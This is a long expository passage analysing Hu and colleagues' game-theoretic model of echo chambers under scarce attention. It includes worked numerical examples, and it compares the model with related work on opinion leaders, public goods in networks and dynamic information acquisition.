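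The proof for large populations takes more work. Anyone who read enough to make up the difference would attract substantial attention from every other player randomising the same way. Since bandwidth is limited, there can be only a few such players, and Hu and colleagues show that their behaviour is inconsistent with that of the many others who do not randomise.

In the 2023 draft, Hu and colleagues proved a weaker result, that echo chambers are the unique *symmetric* equilibrium when attention is scarce and populations are large. Considering only symmetric equilibria excludes one-sided attention by definition, because the two types then behave differently.

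The current paper also allows groups to differ in preferences, bandwidth and visibility. Pure equilibria still exist in all three limits, and they are all echo-chamber equilibria, though the result does not rule out equilibria with random choices. Preferences must become strong in every group, or every group's bandwidth must be close to or below its own threshold, or every group must grow. Making most people inattentive is not enough if a few remain well above their thresholds.

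### Do modern media satisfy the conditions?

Hu and colleagues argue that these limits describe "salient features of modern decision environments". They point to entrenched political preferences, more information than anyone can process, platforms that leave most users barely visible, and contact among huge numbers of people who may never meet.

Surveys support the idea that people have little attention to spare for news. In December 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults felt worn out by the amount of news, and six in ten said they had cut back on news. The share who follow the news all or most of the time fell from 51 percent in 2016 to 36 percent in 2025 (Forman-Katz, 2025, *Americans are following the news less closely than they used to*). The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which covers 48 countries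 and territories, found that 42 percent of people sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29 percent in 2017.

But following less news doesn't necessarily mean receiving less. Forman-Katz notes that 54 percent of American adults say they get political news mostly because they happen to come across it. The game leaves out this exposure, since its players choose where all their attention goes. Lorenzo and Richter's work suggests that unsought news can even make the opposite source the better one to follow.

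The theorem's condition depends on bandwidth relative to φ(λ), a threshold that falls as peers become more visible, so low bandwidth alone is not enough to satisfy it. For example, among four players with a bandwidth of 2 and a visibility of 2, echo chambers are an equilibrium only if β is at most 0.855. Among four players with a bandwidth of 0.8 and a visibility of 10, the limit falls to 0.745, even though they have far less attention to spend. Players in the second group need to read so little to become useful to each other that they are more tempted to switch sides.

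Some people who now pass on news may well be highly visible in this sense. The Reuters Institute reports that 27 percent of people get news from individual creators who specialise in it, and that people find creators easier to understand and more entertaining than traditional outlets. In its separate analysis of people aged 18 to 24, 51 percent said they pay more attention to such creators than to traditional news brands on social media and video platforms. These answers don't measure λ, but they suggest that many people find it easier to learn from a creator than from the original report. Bandwidth falls toward the threshold as audiences lose interest in news, but popular creators also lower the threshold.

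Hu and colleagues acknowledge that platforms amplify a small number of users, and treat the low visibility of everyone else as a reason to expect echo chambers. But those few highly visible users can overturn that conclusion. Suppose each side has one star with a visibility of 10 and any number of followers with visibilities below 1, and everyone has a bandwidth of 2. Neither star has anyone on their own side worth listening to, so in an echo-chamber equilibrium each would spend all their bandwidth on their own-biased source. Either star would then be worth 1.49 units of bandwidth to the other. If β is above 0.226, each star would want to cross over, so echo chambers are not an equilibrium. At a β of 0.8, one-sided attention is an equilibrium, with both stars and all their followers around one source.

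The large-population result requires growth in the number of people worth hearing. Adding a million followers would change nothing, because nobody listens to them. Social media may not provide the required growth. The Reuters Institute cites evidence that ordinary users are posting less and mostly scrolling through what others produce.

Strong preferences provide better support for the claim. In the example with the stars, players with a β of 0.1 would stay on their own side regardless of the number of followers. But surveys of political or media preferences are a poor guide to β. The Reuters Institute finds that 45 percent of people prefer news that doesn't take sides, more than twice the share who prefer news that agrees with them. Every player in the game wants the truth, even those with a β of 0.1, so this preference is compatible with any β. A more useful survey would ask people how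 sure they would have to be that the other candidate was better before they changed their vote.

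## Unequal bandwidth and visibility inside a chamber

Members of a symmetric chamber all read the same amount and listen to one another equally, but real groups usually include someone who follows the news more closely or explains it better. Hu and colleagues model such a person by starting with a symmetric society in which echo chambers are the only equilibrium, then slightly raising one member's bandwidth or visibility. If the increase is small enough, echo chambers remain the only equilibrium, so it affects only how people on that member's side divide their attention.

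### A little more time to read

Suppose Carol and Dan form a chamber of two. Both spoon-feed by default, and their preferences are so strong that neither would ever switch sides. Each has a bandwidth and a visibility of 2. In equilibrium, each gives 1.425 units of attention to the experiment and 0.575 to the other person, and has an 11.6 percent chance of missing a message that the experiment sends.

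Carol then finds another 0.1 units of time and spends it reading. She is now more likely to have the news, so Dan listens to her more. How much more depends on the slope of *h*, the function that gives the attention a peer deserves. The slope is exp(*x*)/[λ(exp(*x*) − 1)], or about 0.658 here. For every extra unit that Carol reads, Dan moves 0.658 units of attention from the experiment to her. That makes Dan less informed, so Carol listens to him less and reads still more.

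Each round of this adjustment is 0.658², or 0.433, times as large as the last. Carol's reading therefore rises by 0.1/(1 − 0.433), or about 0.176, and Dan's falls by 0.658 times as much, or about 0.116. The exact fall is 0.113 because the slope changes slightly as they adjust. Carol started with 5 percent more bandwidth than Dan, and ends up reading 22 percent more and attracting 38 percent more attention.

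The effect is far stronger in a large chamber. With 100 identical members, each reads 0.706 units and receives 0.013 from each peer. If one member's bandwidth rises from 2 to 2.1, she reads 1.25 units and receives 0.45 from each of the other 99, more than 50 times what any of them now receives. Members of a large chamber read barely enough to be worth hearing, where the slope of *h* is close to 1, so each peer gives her almost one more unit of attention for every extra unit she reads.

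If her bandwidth reaches about 2.68, she reads only the experiment. The others each give her 1.31 units, use the remaining 0.69 to read the experiment, and ignore one another. This figure doesn't depend on how many others there are.

### Why all the others read less

With three or more members, the result is less obvious. If Carol reads more and Dan responds by reading much less, a third member might have to read more to make up for him. Hu and colleagues rule this out using the fact that each member receives the same attention from every peer.

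For members numbered 1 to *N*, all above their thresholds, the bandwidth constraints are

*x*ᵢ + Σ *h*(*x*ⱼ, λⱼ) = τᵢ, with the sum over all *j* other than *i*.

Let *g*ⱼ be the slope of *h* for member *j*, which lies between 0 and 1. If only member 1's bandwidth changes, small changes in reading must satisfy

*dx*ᵢ + Σ *g*ⱼ*dx*ⱼ = *d*τᵢ, again with the sum over all *j* other than *i*,

where *d*τᵢ is zero for everyone except member 1. The matrix of coefficients, *M*, has ones on its diagonal and *g*ⱼ everywhere else in column *j*. It can be split into two parts:

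*M* = diag(1−*g*₁, …, 1−*g*_N) + **1g**ᵀ.

The first part is diagonal, so on its own it would leave the members independent of one another. In the second part, every row is the same list of slopes, so it has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. All the influence between members therefore passes through one number, *s* = Σ *g*ⱼ*dx*ⱼ, now summed over everyone. Each equation becomes

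(1−*g*ᵢ)*dx*ᵢ + *s* = *d*τᵢ.

Write *r*ᵢ for *g*ᵢ/(1−*g*ᵢ) and *R* for the sum of all the *r*ᵢ. Solving each equation for *dx*ᵢ and substituting into the definition of *s* gives *s* = *r*₁*d*τ₁/(1+*R*). This is positive but smaller than *d*τ₁, so

- member 1 reads more: *dx*₁ = (*d*τ₁ − *s*)/(1−*g*₁);
- every other member reads less: *dx*ⱼ = −*s*/(1−*g*ⱼ).

Hu and colleagues reach the same answer with the Sherman-Morrison formula, a standard rule for inverting a matrix after adding a rank-one matrix to it:

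(*A* + **uv**ᵀ)⁻¹ = *A*⁻¹ − *A*⁻¹**uv**ᵀ*A*⁻¹/(1 + **v**ᵀ*A*⁻¹**u**).

Here *A* is the diagonal part, **u** is a column of ones and **v** is the list of slopes. Members who read more receive more attention, so member 1 also attracts more attention from each peer, and everyone else attracts less.

### Who benefits from the extra reading

Dan reads less than before, but he also gains. A member who gives a peer the right amount of attention is left with a risk from that peer equal to λ/(λ−1) times the chance that the peer missed the message. As long as all members are above their thresholds, multiplying these risks together gives member *i*'s disruption probability:

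*D*ᵢ = exp(−*X*) × the product of λⱼ/(λⱼ−1) over all *i*'s peers,

where *X* is the total reading of the whole chamber. If these members are also equally visible, *D* is the same for all of them, even when their bandwidths differ. The chance of missing the message falls from 11.6 to 10.9 percent for Carol and Dan alike. Carol gets only about 60 percent of the benefit that the extra time would have brought if Dan had kept reading as before.

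In a symmetric chamber, a small increase in one member's bandwidth raises total reading by 1/(1+(*N*−1)*g*) times that increase, so everyone benefits. In the chamber of 100, raising one member's bandwidth to 2.1 lowers every member's chance of missing the message from 13.4 to 12.2 percent. Each member would gain about as much from 0.1 more units of their own bandwidth if nobody else's reading changed.

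This conclusion depends on the symmetry. Hu and colleagues note that total reading can rise or fall if members differ to begin with. Suppose Dan and a third member, Erin, each have a bandwidth of 2.2 and Carol has 2, with everyone's visibility still at 2. Carol reads 0.693 units, just too little for anyone to listen to her, and the other two read 1.547 each. All three have a 9.07 percent chance of missing the message.

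If Carol's bandwidth rises to 2.1, she reads 1.017 units and becomes worth hearing, but Dan and Erin each cut their reading to 1.374. Their total reading falls, and all three now have a 9.26 percent chance of missing the message. Carol is worse informed despite having more time, because two better readers have started to rely on her. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a keen reader helps a group of equals, but not that more time for any member always helps.

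### A more visible member

Greater visibility has two opposing effects on the attention a member attracts. It lowers the amount she must read before anyone listens to her, from 0.693 units at a visibility of 2 to 0.223 at a visibility of 5. But it also makes her peers respond less to each extra unit she reads, because they need less time to get the message from someone who explains things clearly. In a symmetric chamber of two with a bandwidth of 2, the slope of *h* is 0.658 when both members have a visibility of 2 and 0.259 when both have a visibility of 5.

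The net effect depends on the sign of the derivative of *h* with respect to λ, holding reading fixed:

∂*h*/∂λ = (1/λ)[1/(λ−1) − *h*].

A small increase in a member's visibility, λ, leads each peer to give her more attention if the attention she already receives from each is less than 1/(λ−1). If Carol and Dan both have a visibility of 2, each receives 0.575 units and the threshold is 1, so a small increase in Carol's visibility leads Dan to give her more attention. That leaves him less time to read, and Carol responds by reading more. If both have a visibility of 5, each receives 0.521 units, which is above the threshold of 0.25. A small increase in Carol's visibility then frees some of Dan's time for reading, and Carol reads less and attracts less attention. When both have a visibility of about 2.65, a small increase leaves everyone's attention unchanged.

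Larger changes can be worked out from the same equations. In the following table, both bandwidths are 2 and Dan's visibility stays at 2.

| Carol's visibility | Carol's reading | Attention Carol receives | Carol's chance of missing the message | Dan's chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.07 | 0 | 9.3% | 13.5% | 11.4% |
| 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 11.1% | 12.5% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
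| 2.5 | 1.47 | 0.65 | 11.9% | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 1.37 | 0.49 | 11.2% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.31 | 10.5% | 5.8% | 8.2% |

Hu and colleagues prove that slightly increasing one member's visibility in a symmetric chamber always reduces the members' total expected loss. But the member who becomes more visible may not benefit. When Carol's visibility rises from 2 to 2.5, Dan learns more from her but reads less himself, so she has less to learn from him and ends up slightly worse off. When both start with a visibility of 5, a small increase in Carol's helps them both, because Dan uses the time he saves to read more.

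The first row shows that the theorem doesn't extend to large changes. A small cut in Carol's visibility, from 2 to 1.8, makes the pair worse informed on average, but a cut to 1.5 makes them better informed than they were at 2. At 1.5, Carol is no longer worth listening to, so Dan spends all his time reading, and Carol gains more from his reading than he loses by ignoring her.

### Core and periphery

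When a society is unequal from the start, each echo chamber has a core of members who read enough to exceed their own thresholds and a periphery of members who don't. Everybody ignores the periphery. Core members read the primary source and listen to every other core member. Peripheral members who have enough time to read the source do so, and also listen to the whole core. The rest get all their news second-hand and may follow only part of the core.

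They all choose in the same order. The first moment of attention to a core member is worth λ(1 − exp(−*x*)) times as much as a moment of reading the source, and this value is the same for every listener. Suppose the core has three members:

- Ann has a visibility of 4 and an 80 percent chance of having the message, so her value is 3.2;
- Ben has a visibility of 3 and a 70 percent chance, so his value is 2.1;
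- Cleo has a visibility of 2 and a 60 percent chance, so her value is 1.2.

The source itself has a value of 1. A peripheral member with a bandwidth below 0.32 listens only to Ann. With more time he adds Ben, then Cleo once his bandwidth exceeds 0.98, and he starts reading the source at about 1.34. Nobody follows Cleo without also following Ann and Ben. (Ann, Ben and Cleo can't follow themselves, of course.)

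Hu and colleagues call this pattern a directed nested split graph, meaning that a shorter list of contacts is always contained in a longer one, except that no one can appear on his own list. They take the term from Sadler and Golub's *Games on Endogenous Networks* (2021), which studies people who choose both their contacts and their actions, and finds that such networks arise when more central people are also more attractive contacts. Economists have used similar networks to describe lending between banks, so finding this pattern in data would not by itself show that scarce attention caused it.

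### The law of the few

Galeotti and Goyal (2008) had already shown in *The Law of the Few* that a small core can emerge even among identical people. The title refers to the finding that most members of a group get much of their information from a small minority who closely resemble everyone else.

In Galeotti and Goyal's game, each player can gather any amount of information at a cost of *c* per unit, or form a link to another player at a fixed cost *k*. A link lets each player use what the other has gathered. The value of information rises with the amount available, but at a diminishing rate. A player with no links would gather an amount *ŷ*, at which one more unit is worth exactly *c*.

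In a strict equilibrium, any player who changed strategy alone would do worse. If a link costs less than gathering *ŷ* oneself, every strict equilibrium has the same form. The group gathers exactly *ŷ* in total, however large it is. A few hubs do all the gathering and are linked to each other, and everyone else forms a link to every hub.

A link is worthwhile only if gathering the same information would cost more than *k*, so each hub must gather more than *k*/*c*. Together the hubs gather *ŷ*, so there must be fewer than *cŷ*/*k* of them. For example, suppose an amount *y* of information is worth log(1+*y*), *c* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.2. Then *ŷ* is 1, and there can be at most two hubs, regardless of the group's size.

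Very small differences can determine who becomes a hub. Galeotti and Goyal find that if linking costs are low enough and one player has a slightly lower cost of gathering information than the others, that player is the only hub in every strict equilibrium. Carol's extra bandwidth has a similar effect, but in Hu and colleagues' game inequality arises only if people differ at the start. People in that game can divide their attention as finely as they like, so no fixed cost makes them concentrate on a few contacts.

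The models also differ in who bears the burden. In the example above, gathering the information lowers the single hub's payoff by 0.5, while a link lowers everyone else's by 0.2 and gives them the same benefit. The hub would prefer that someone else did the work, and she gathers too little because she ignores the information's value to others. A group of eight would do best if she gathered 15 units instead of 1. In the game of Hu and colleagues, using attention up to the limit doesn't lower anyone's payoff, and equally visible core members end up equally well informed.

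When information can travel through several people, Galeotti and Goyal also find equilibria with "connectors", who gather no information themselves but link those who do to everyone else. Connectors can't arise in Hu and colleagues' game because news passes between players only once, so someone who never reads the source has nothing to pass on, even with a large following. This is a serious limitation when applying the game to social media, where many popular accounts mainly repeat what others have posted.

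### Opinion leaders in Decatur

The sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld gave the classic account of opinion leaders, who pick things up from the press and radio and pass them on to less active people they know. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz reviewed several tests of this idea and found that they largely supported it.

*Decatur* (Kollár, 2015) describes one of those tests in detail, a survey in Decatur, Illinois. Interviewers questioned some 700 women repeatedly during 1945 about shopping, fashion, public affairs and films. A woman counted as an opinion leader in one of these areas if she reported in two interviews that someone had recently asked her advice about it, or if she reported this only once but thought people consulted her more often than they consulted other women.

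Shopping leaders came from every social level, making up 27 percent of high-status women, 24 percent of middle-status women and 21 percent of low-status women. Galeotti and Goyal cite the Decatur study as evidence that leaders closely resemble everyone else, and these figures fit that claim well. But leadership varied more with age, family and sociability. Among married women under 45 with at least two children, 38 percent were leaders, compared with 16 to 23 percent in the other age and family groups. The most sociable women were about two and a half times as likely to be leaders as the least sociable.

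Someone who runs a large household learns more about products first-hand, much as a player in the game learns more by reading more. Sociability has no clear counterpart in the game, where everyone can listen to anyone and nobody starts with more friends. It may be closer to visibility, or people may become more sociable because others seek their advice. The Decatur figures support the broad idea of a core and a periphery, but they are consistent with both models. A better test would be to give some members of a group more time to read and measure how much the others cut back on their own reading.

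### Capping and boosting users' reach

Hu and colleagues apply their result on visibility to policies that limit how far users' posts can spread. Politicians and platforms took up such measures after the 2021 attack on the United States Capitol, partly to slow the spread of misinformation. Hu and colleagues report, for example, that Meta substantially reduces a user's visibility after the user posts 25 articles in a day. They warn that such policies can have unexpected effects on attention and make people worse informed.

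The warning is reasonable but narrow. Messages in the game are always true, so a limit on reach can only prevent people from hearing the truth. The policies exist because many messages in practice are false. The model shows how a limit could do harm, but not whether that harm exceeds the benefit of stopping false stories.

Even with honest users, the harm depends on the size of the cap. The theorem covers slight changes, but a limit that sharply reduces someone's reach may be closer to the first row of the table, where cutting Carol's visibility to 1.5 leaves the pair better informed on average, although Dan is worse off. Limiting posts is also not the same as limiting visibility, since a user who posts 40 articles a day might become easier to follow after cutting back to 25.

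If a platform boosts Carol by raising her visibility from 2 to 10, both members become better informed. Her messages are clearer, but she reads less than before, so she is less likely to have seen the news first-hand. A large boost can also draw people over from the other side, as in the earlier example of the two stars.

In the model, boosting the original source informs people better than boosting the people who repeat it. Suppose Carol and Dan again both start with a visibility of 2. Making both of them 10 percent more visible lowers their chance of missing the message from 11.6 to 11.0 percent. Making the experiment 10 percent more visible lowers it to 9.6 percent, because each hour of reading then yields more and both of them have more to pass on.

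## Welfare and the effect of forced exposure to both sides

Joining an echo chamber never leaves a player in this game worse off than reading alone. A member with a bandwidth of 2 who found the others useless could ignore them, read full time and have a 13.5 percent chance of missing a message, so listening to them can only lower that chance. Whether echo chambers harm their members therefore depends on the alternative. Hu and colleagues consider two alternatives, a single source that reports on both sides and the division of attention that a planner would choose for the whole society.

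### Free-riding on other people's reading

Reading the primary source helps the reader and everyone who listens to the reader, while attention to a peer helps only the listener. Players count only their own losses, so they free-ride on each other's reading, which means they read too little themselves and listen too much.

Carol and Dan each have a bandwidth and a visibility of 2 and, in equilibrium, an 11.57 percent chance of missing the experiment's message. If Carol moves 0.1 units of attention from Dan to the experiment while Dan changes nothing, her chance rises to 11.63 percent and his falls to 11.19 percent. Dan gains more than six times as much as Carol loses, but she considers only her own chance, so she won't make the change. If they both made it, each would have an 11.3 percent chance of missing the message, and both would be better off than in equilibrium.

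### Why larger chambers eventually do worse

A new member gives the others one more person to hear the news from, but also one more reason to read less. Hu and colleagues prove that in a symmetric society the second effect eventually wins, so that further growth raises every member's expected loss. With a visibility and bandwidth of 2, this happens once a chamber has more than three members:

| Members | Reading by each | Total reading | Total reading above the threshold | Chance of missing the message |
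|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.31 | 13.5% |
| 2 | 1.43 | 2.85 | 1.46 | 11.6% |
| 3 | 1.18 | 3.55 | 1.47 | 11.5% |
| 4 | 1.06 | 4.23 | 1.45 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 0.93 | 5.58 | 1.42 | 12.1% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 70.6 | 1.32 | 13.4% |

Hu and colleagues explain the decline by saying that total reading in the chamber eventually falls. That can't be quite right, because every member reads more than φ(λ), so the total grows without limit as people join. What eventually falls is the total above the threshold, *E* = *n*[*x*(*n*) − φ(λ)]. Each member's disruption probability is

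*D* = (1 − 1/λ) exp(−*E*),

so it rises whenever *E* falls. Their proof in fact concerns *E*, and the theorem stands. Reading up to the threshold of 0.693 units does nothing for the others.

Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, found the same tension in a more general setting, where people on a network contribute to something their neighbours can also use. A new link gives people access to more of it but weakens their incentive to contribute, so a society can be better off without some links.

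### One source for both sides

Some people worried about echo chambers have built services that show readers every side. Hu and colleagues give the example of AllSides.com, which presents views from across the political spectrum. They model such a service as a "mega source" that announces whichever state is true and replaces the two biased sources, so nobody can go back to them. For the parents, this would be a single journal that publishes the results of both experiments.

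Suppose a parent reads the merged journal, listens to some friends and hears nothing. If *D* is the chance that a message misses this parent by every route, silence now has probability *D* in both states. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the default is right is then

(*D*/2) / (*D*/2 + *D*/2) = 1/2.

Silence is now uninformative, so the parent still chooses the default. Only the message against the default can therefore improve the parent's decision, as before.

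Merging the journals changes whom a parent can learn from. A spoon-feeding parent who reads the merged journal may come across either result, and can pass on the one that would change a baby-led-weaning parent's mind. Parents on the other side are now as useful to learn from as parents on one's own side. With *N* players of each type, everyone therefore divides attention, and has the same disruption probability, as in a single echo chamber of 2*N* members. For a visibility and bandwidth of 2, the change is as follows.

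| Players on each side | Echo chambers | Merged source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.6% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| 100 | 13.42% | 13.48% |

With three players on each side, merging the sources raises the chance of missing the message from 0.115 to 0.121. This increase comes entirely from free-riding. Each player now has five people to rely on instead of two, so each cuts their reading from 1.18 units to 0.93, and the lost reading outweighs the benefit of the extra contacts. If everyone kept reading 1.18 units and spread their remaining attention over all five contacts, the chance would fall to 0.105.

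Hu and colleagues prove that the merged source makes everyone worse off in large symmetric societies, but their proof doesn't cover small or unequal ones. As the population grows, both columns of the table approach 13.5 percent, the figure for someone who reads alone, so the difference between them disappears. In this example the difference is greatest with four players on each side, at about two thirds of a percentage point. The theorem therefore gives good reason to doubt that exposure to both sides must improve decisions, but little reason to expect serious damage from it.

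### What could reverse the verdict

The model's formulas allow some exceptions. When the bandwidth is 4 instead of 2 and each side has two players, the merged source lowers the chance of missing the message from 0.92 to 0.83 percent. With three players on each side, it raises that chance from 0.81 to 0.94 percent.

The effect of a merged source also depends on what it replaces. With two players on each side and a β of 0.9, the only pure equilibrium is one-sided attention. A merged source would leave everyone's chance of missing the message at 11.7 percent, but would let the type that had been acting against its default return to that default. That type's expected loss would fall from 0.058 to 0.053, and the other type's would stay the same. Hu and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the result follows from their formulas.

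The model assumes that a unit of attention to the merged source is as likely to yield either message, when true, as a unit of attention to the source specialising in that message. This makes forced exposure look better than it would in a more realistic model, because readers of real balanced coverage spend some of their time on material that could never change their decision. If a balanced journal took twice as long to read, so that its visibility was 0.5 instead of 1, the chance of missing the message with three players on each side would be about 33 percent.

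Other assumptions work against the merged source. One is that only losses from wrong choices count. Suppose again that there are three players on each side. In the echo chambers, a player learns the truth for certain only when the default is wrong and the news gets through, which happens 44 percent of the time. With the merged source, a player learns it 88 percent of the time, and the average probability that players assign to the true state rises from 90 to 94 percent. The merged source also stops silence from driving the two sides apart. Two players on opposite sides who have heard nothing would each be about 90 percent confident in their own default in the echo chambers, but both are at 50 percent with the merged source.

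The merged source gives people more accurate beliefs but slightly worse decisions. Both can happen because much of what people learn confirms a choice they would have made anyway. The model gives no weight to whether citizens agree on the facts or know why they are right. Someone who values either goal could reasonably accept a small increase in mistakes to achieve it.

It also ignores the effects of one player's decision on others. Some of these effects would not change the verdict. For example, if every wrong choice also harmed a bystander by a fixed amount, echo chambers would still be better because they produce fewer wrong choices. This argument doesn't apply to voting, because the effect of a vote depends on how other people vote.

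Suppose the six players elect a candidate by majority. The three whose default is right always vote for the better candidate, so that candidate wins if at least one of the other three gets the news. If none of them does, the election is tied. This happens 2.9 percent of the time in the echo chambers. With the merged source, it happens only 1.1 percent of the time, even though each voter is slightly more likely to make a mistake, because the news can also reach those three from the other side. This is an inference from the model, which doesn't include elections. With many more voters, a tie would be very unlikely under either arrangement.

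In models with other mechanisms, mixing can leave people less well informed. In *Optimal Echo Chambers* (2020), people don't know which sources are good. They can benefit from using only reports close to what they already expected, since those are more likely to come from a high-quality source. Forcing them to take in a wider range can then make their beliefs less accurate. In *Why Echo Chambers are Useful*, Jann and Schottmuller study people who choose whom to talk to and can lie. They find that splitting into small groups of similar people can improve everybody's information, and that polarised preferences create the need to split.

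These results strengthen the case against forced mixing, but they don't support the argument about free-riding. *Learning from Shared News*, by Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, is more favourable to news aggregators. In its model, people misjudge how selectively their friends share news, and aggregators can reduce the resulting polarisation. Players in the model of Hu and colleagues never make this error, and that model measures success by the quality of decisions instead of polarisation. Field experiments on exposure to opposing views can partly settle which account fits better.

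### What a planner would choose

A planner minimising the total expected loss would count the benefit that each person's reading brings to others. With two players of the same type, a visibility of 2 and a bandwidth of 1, the planner's best arrangement is unequal. One player gives the source all of his attention, and the other gives it 0.73 units and listens to the first player with the remaining 0.27.

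| Arrangement | First player's chance of missing the message | Second player's chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (0.85 units of reading each) | 36.4% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Best equal division (about 0.90 each) | 36.3% | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| Planner's optimum (1 and 0.73) | 36.8% | 35.5% | 36.1% |

The full-time reader gets nothing from the partnership, and the other player gets more than in equilibrium. Total welfare is the same whichever player does the reading, so there are two optimal arrangements, but a compromise halfway between them is worse than either. Because the problem is non-convex in this way, the usual method of looking for a point where small changes bring no improvement may find a poor compromise instead of an optimum. Hu and colleagues therefore describe the optimum fully only in special cases, and otherwise work with limits.

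A planner could improve on the equilibrium only slightly with two players, but by more in a large population. With a visibility and bandwidth of 2, the equilibrium chance of missing the message approaches 13.5 percent as a chamber grows. A planner who had to treat everyone alike would have each member read about 1.25 units instead of just over 0.69, which would lower the chance to 9.8 percent. A planner who could treat people differently could bring the average chance close to 3.1 percent.

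The planner assigns a few people on each side to read full time. All the others stop reading and divide their attention evenly among these readers. Suppose *K* of a side's *N* members are readers. Each reader is worse off than a listener by a fixed amount, which adds a loss proportional to *K*. Each listener's risk exceeds its lowest possible value by an amount proportional to 1/*K*, so the listeners' combined loss is roughly proportional to *N*/*K*. The sum of the two losses is smallest when *K* is proportional to √*N*. A side that becomes 100 times larger therefore needs only about ten times as many readers, and their share of the population approaches zero as the side grows.

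In a chamber of 100, the best number of readers under this scheme is seven. Each reader has a 13.5 percent chance of missing the message, almost the same as the 13.4 percent in equilibrium. For the other 93, the chance falls from 13.4 to 3.7 percent.

Even so, the arrangement would collapse if people were free to choose, because a reader who stopped reading and listened to the other six would cut his own chance of missing the message to 3.8 percent. Each of the seven would want to quit, so somebody would have to pay them or otherwise hold them to the task. Bramoullé and Kranton likewise find that specialisation can benefit society when the contributors are collectively linked to many people. Specialisation can also be an equilibrium in their game, though it never is in the symmetric chambers of Hu and colleagues.

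### When the optimum keeps the two sides apart

Free-riding makes the equilibrium inefficient, but Hu and colleagues prove that when bandwidth is only slightly above the threshold, every optimal arrangement is almost an echo chamber. Attention that a player gives to the opposite source can help only other people, and that help is tiny so close to the threshold, while the player gives up attention that would have improved his own decision. If Δ is the distance between bandwidth and the threshold, a planner would have each player give the opposite source an amount of attention at most of order Δ². The equilibrium's welfare shortfall is also at most of order Δ², so it vanishes as bandwidth falls to the threshold.

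In large populations, the planner who treats everyone alike also keeps the sides apart. The shortfall remains however many people join, including both the difference between 13.5 and 9.8 percent and the further difference between 9.8 and 3.1 percent. It arises here because people read too little, and sending them to the other side's source would not correct it.

A more general result covers any planner who must treat the two sides as mirror images, even if members of the same side have different tasks. Suppose a spoon-feeding parent gives some attention to the opposite source, and her counterpart on the other side does the reverse. If she moves that attention to her own-biased source, her own decision improves. Listeners on her side gain at least as much as her listeners on the other side lose, because extra reading helps listeners more when the reader already knows more. The original arrangement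 was therefore not optimal. Hu and colleagues don't show that every optimum without this symmetry keeps the sides apart in a large population, though their scheme of √*N* readers does keep them apart.

These results are all for two separate sources. A planner could do better still with a merged source, because the same people could read for both sides. Two chambers of 100 people need fourteen full-time readers in total, and their members have an average 4.4 percent chance of missing the message. If seven people read a merged source for all 200, the average falls to 4.0 percent. Balanced exposure would then help, provided that someone made sure those seven people kept reading.

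## Waiting costs, noisy sources and more than two options

So far, players have divided a fixed bandwidth once, at no cost, and then decided. A real reader can stop as soon as something convincing turns up, or give up when reading takes too long. Che and Mierendorff's main model allows a single reader to do both, and some readers then do best by following the other side's source.

### A reader who can stop at any time

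In this model, every moment of reading lowers a voter's payoff, and he can make up his mind whenever he likes. He can follow the own-biased source, whose silence makes him steadily more confident, until he is sure enough to stop. Or he can follow the opposite source, hoping for proof that he is right. Its silence makes him less confident, and if he becomes undecided, he divides his attention evenly between the two sources. Silence then no longer changes his belief, so he keeps reading until one of them gives him proof. He never makes the wrong choice this way, though he may have to read for a long time.

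Suppose a wrong vote costs 1, a unit of reading costs 0.1, and a source with a message delivers it at an average rate of one per unit of full attention. A voter following the own-biased source should stop at 90 percent confidence, when a further moment of reading reduces the expected loss from mistakes by only as much as it costs. The two strategies then compare as follows:

| Initial confidence | Source followed first | Average reading | Chance of a mistake | Total expected loss |
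|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Own-biased | 1.41 | 6.7% | 0.208 |
| 60% | Opposite | 1.96 | 0 | 0.196 |
| 85% | Own-biased | 0.45 | 9.4% | 0.139 |
| 85% | Opposite | 1.56 | 0 | 0.156 |

The voter who starts at 85 percent is already close to stopping, so the own-biased source offers a quick decision and a modest improvement in accuracy. The voter who starts at 60 percent would have to read for some time either way, so does better to make certain. The dividing line in this example is about 78.5 percent. Che and Mierendorff prove that the same pattern holds whenever a unit of reading reduces the reader's payoff by a small enough amount: people with extreme beliefs don't read, those with somewhat less extreme beliefs follow their own side's source, and moderates follow the other side's. In this example, nobody starts with the opposite source if the reduction is more than about 0.12, and nobody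 reads at all if it is more than 0.5.

Che and Mierendorff call the result for moderates an "anti-echo chamber" effect. Suppose the left-wing candidate is better. Of the voters who start out 85 percent sure that the right-wing candidate is better, 37 percent discover their mistake and the other 63 percent stop looking for information once they are 90 percent sure. Those who start out 60 percent sure become undecided, consult sources on both sides and eventually learn the truth.

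Doubling both losses changes nothing in the game of Hu and colleagues, but here doubling the loss from a wrong vote has the same effect as halving the cost of reading. It raises the dividing line from 78.5 to 93 percent, so voters follow their own side's source only if they start between 93 and 95 percent.

An approaching deadline has the opposite effect. A voter with time for only one more look should use the own-biased source, for the same reason as in the static case. Che and Mierendorff therefore expect readers to shift toward their own side as an election approaches, and cite Natalie Stroud's finding that partisan media use intensified toward election day in 2004. On this view, the static game describes the last days of a campaign better than the months before them.

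If every reader comes across a little news from both sides by accident, whatever he chooses, following the opposite source remains worthwhile at higher reading costs. That strategy ends in divided attention anyway, so readers who follow it lose less from having to see both sides.

### Two readers and two periods

Hu and colleagues add a second player to a simplified version of this problem. Alan thinks the state is probably +1, and Bob is equally confident that it is −1. Either mistake reduces a player's payoff by 1. In the first period, each player divides his bandwidth between the primary sources. He then either decides or incurs a waiting cost *c* for a second period with the same bandwidth, in which he can also listen to the other player.

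Suppose Alan is alone, with a bandwidth of 1.5 and a prior of 0.6. He has three plans worth considering:

| Plan | Chance of having to wait | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Own-biased source for one period | 0 | 8.9% |
| Own-biased source for up to two periods | 69% | 2.0% |
| Opposite source for up to two periods | 53% | 3.0% |

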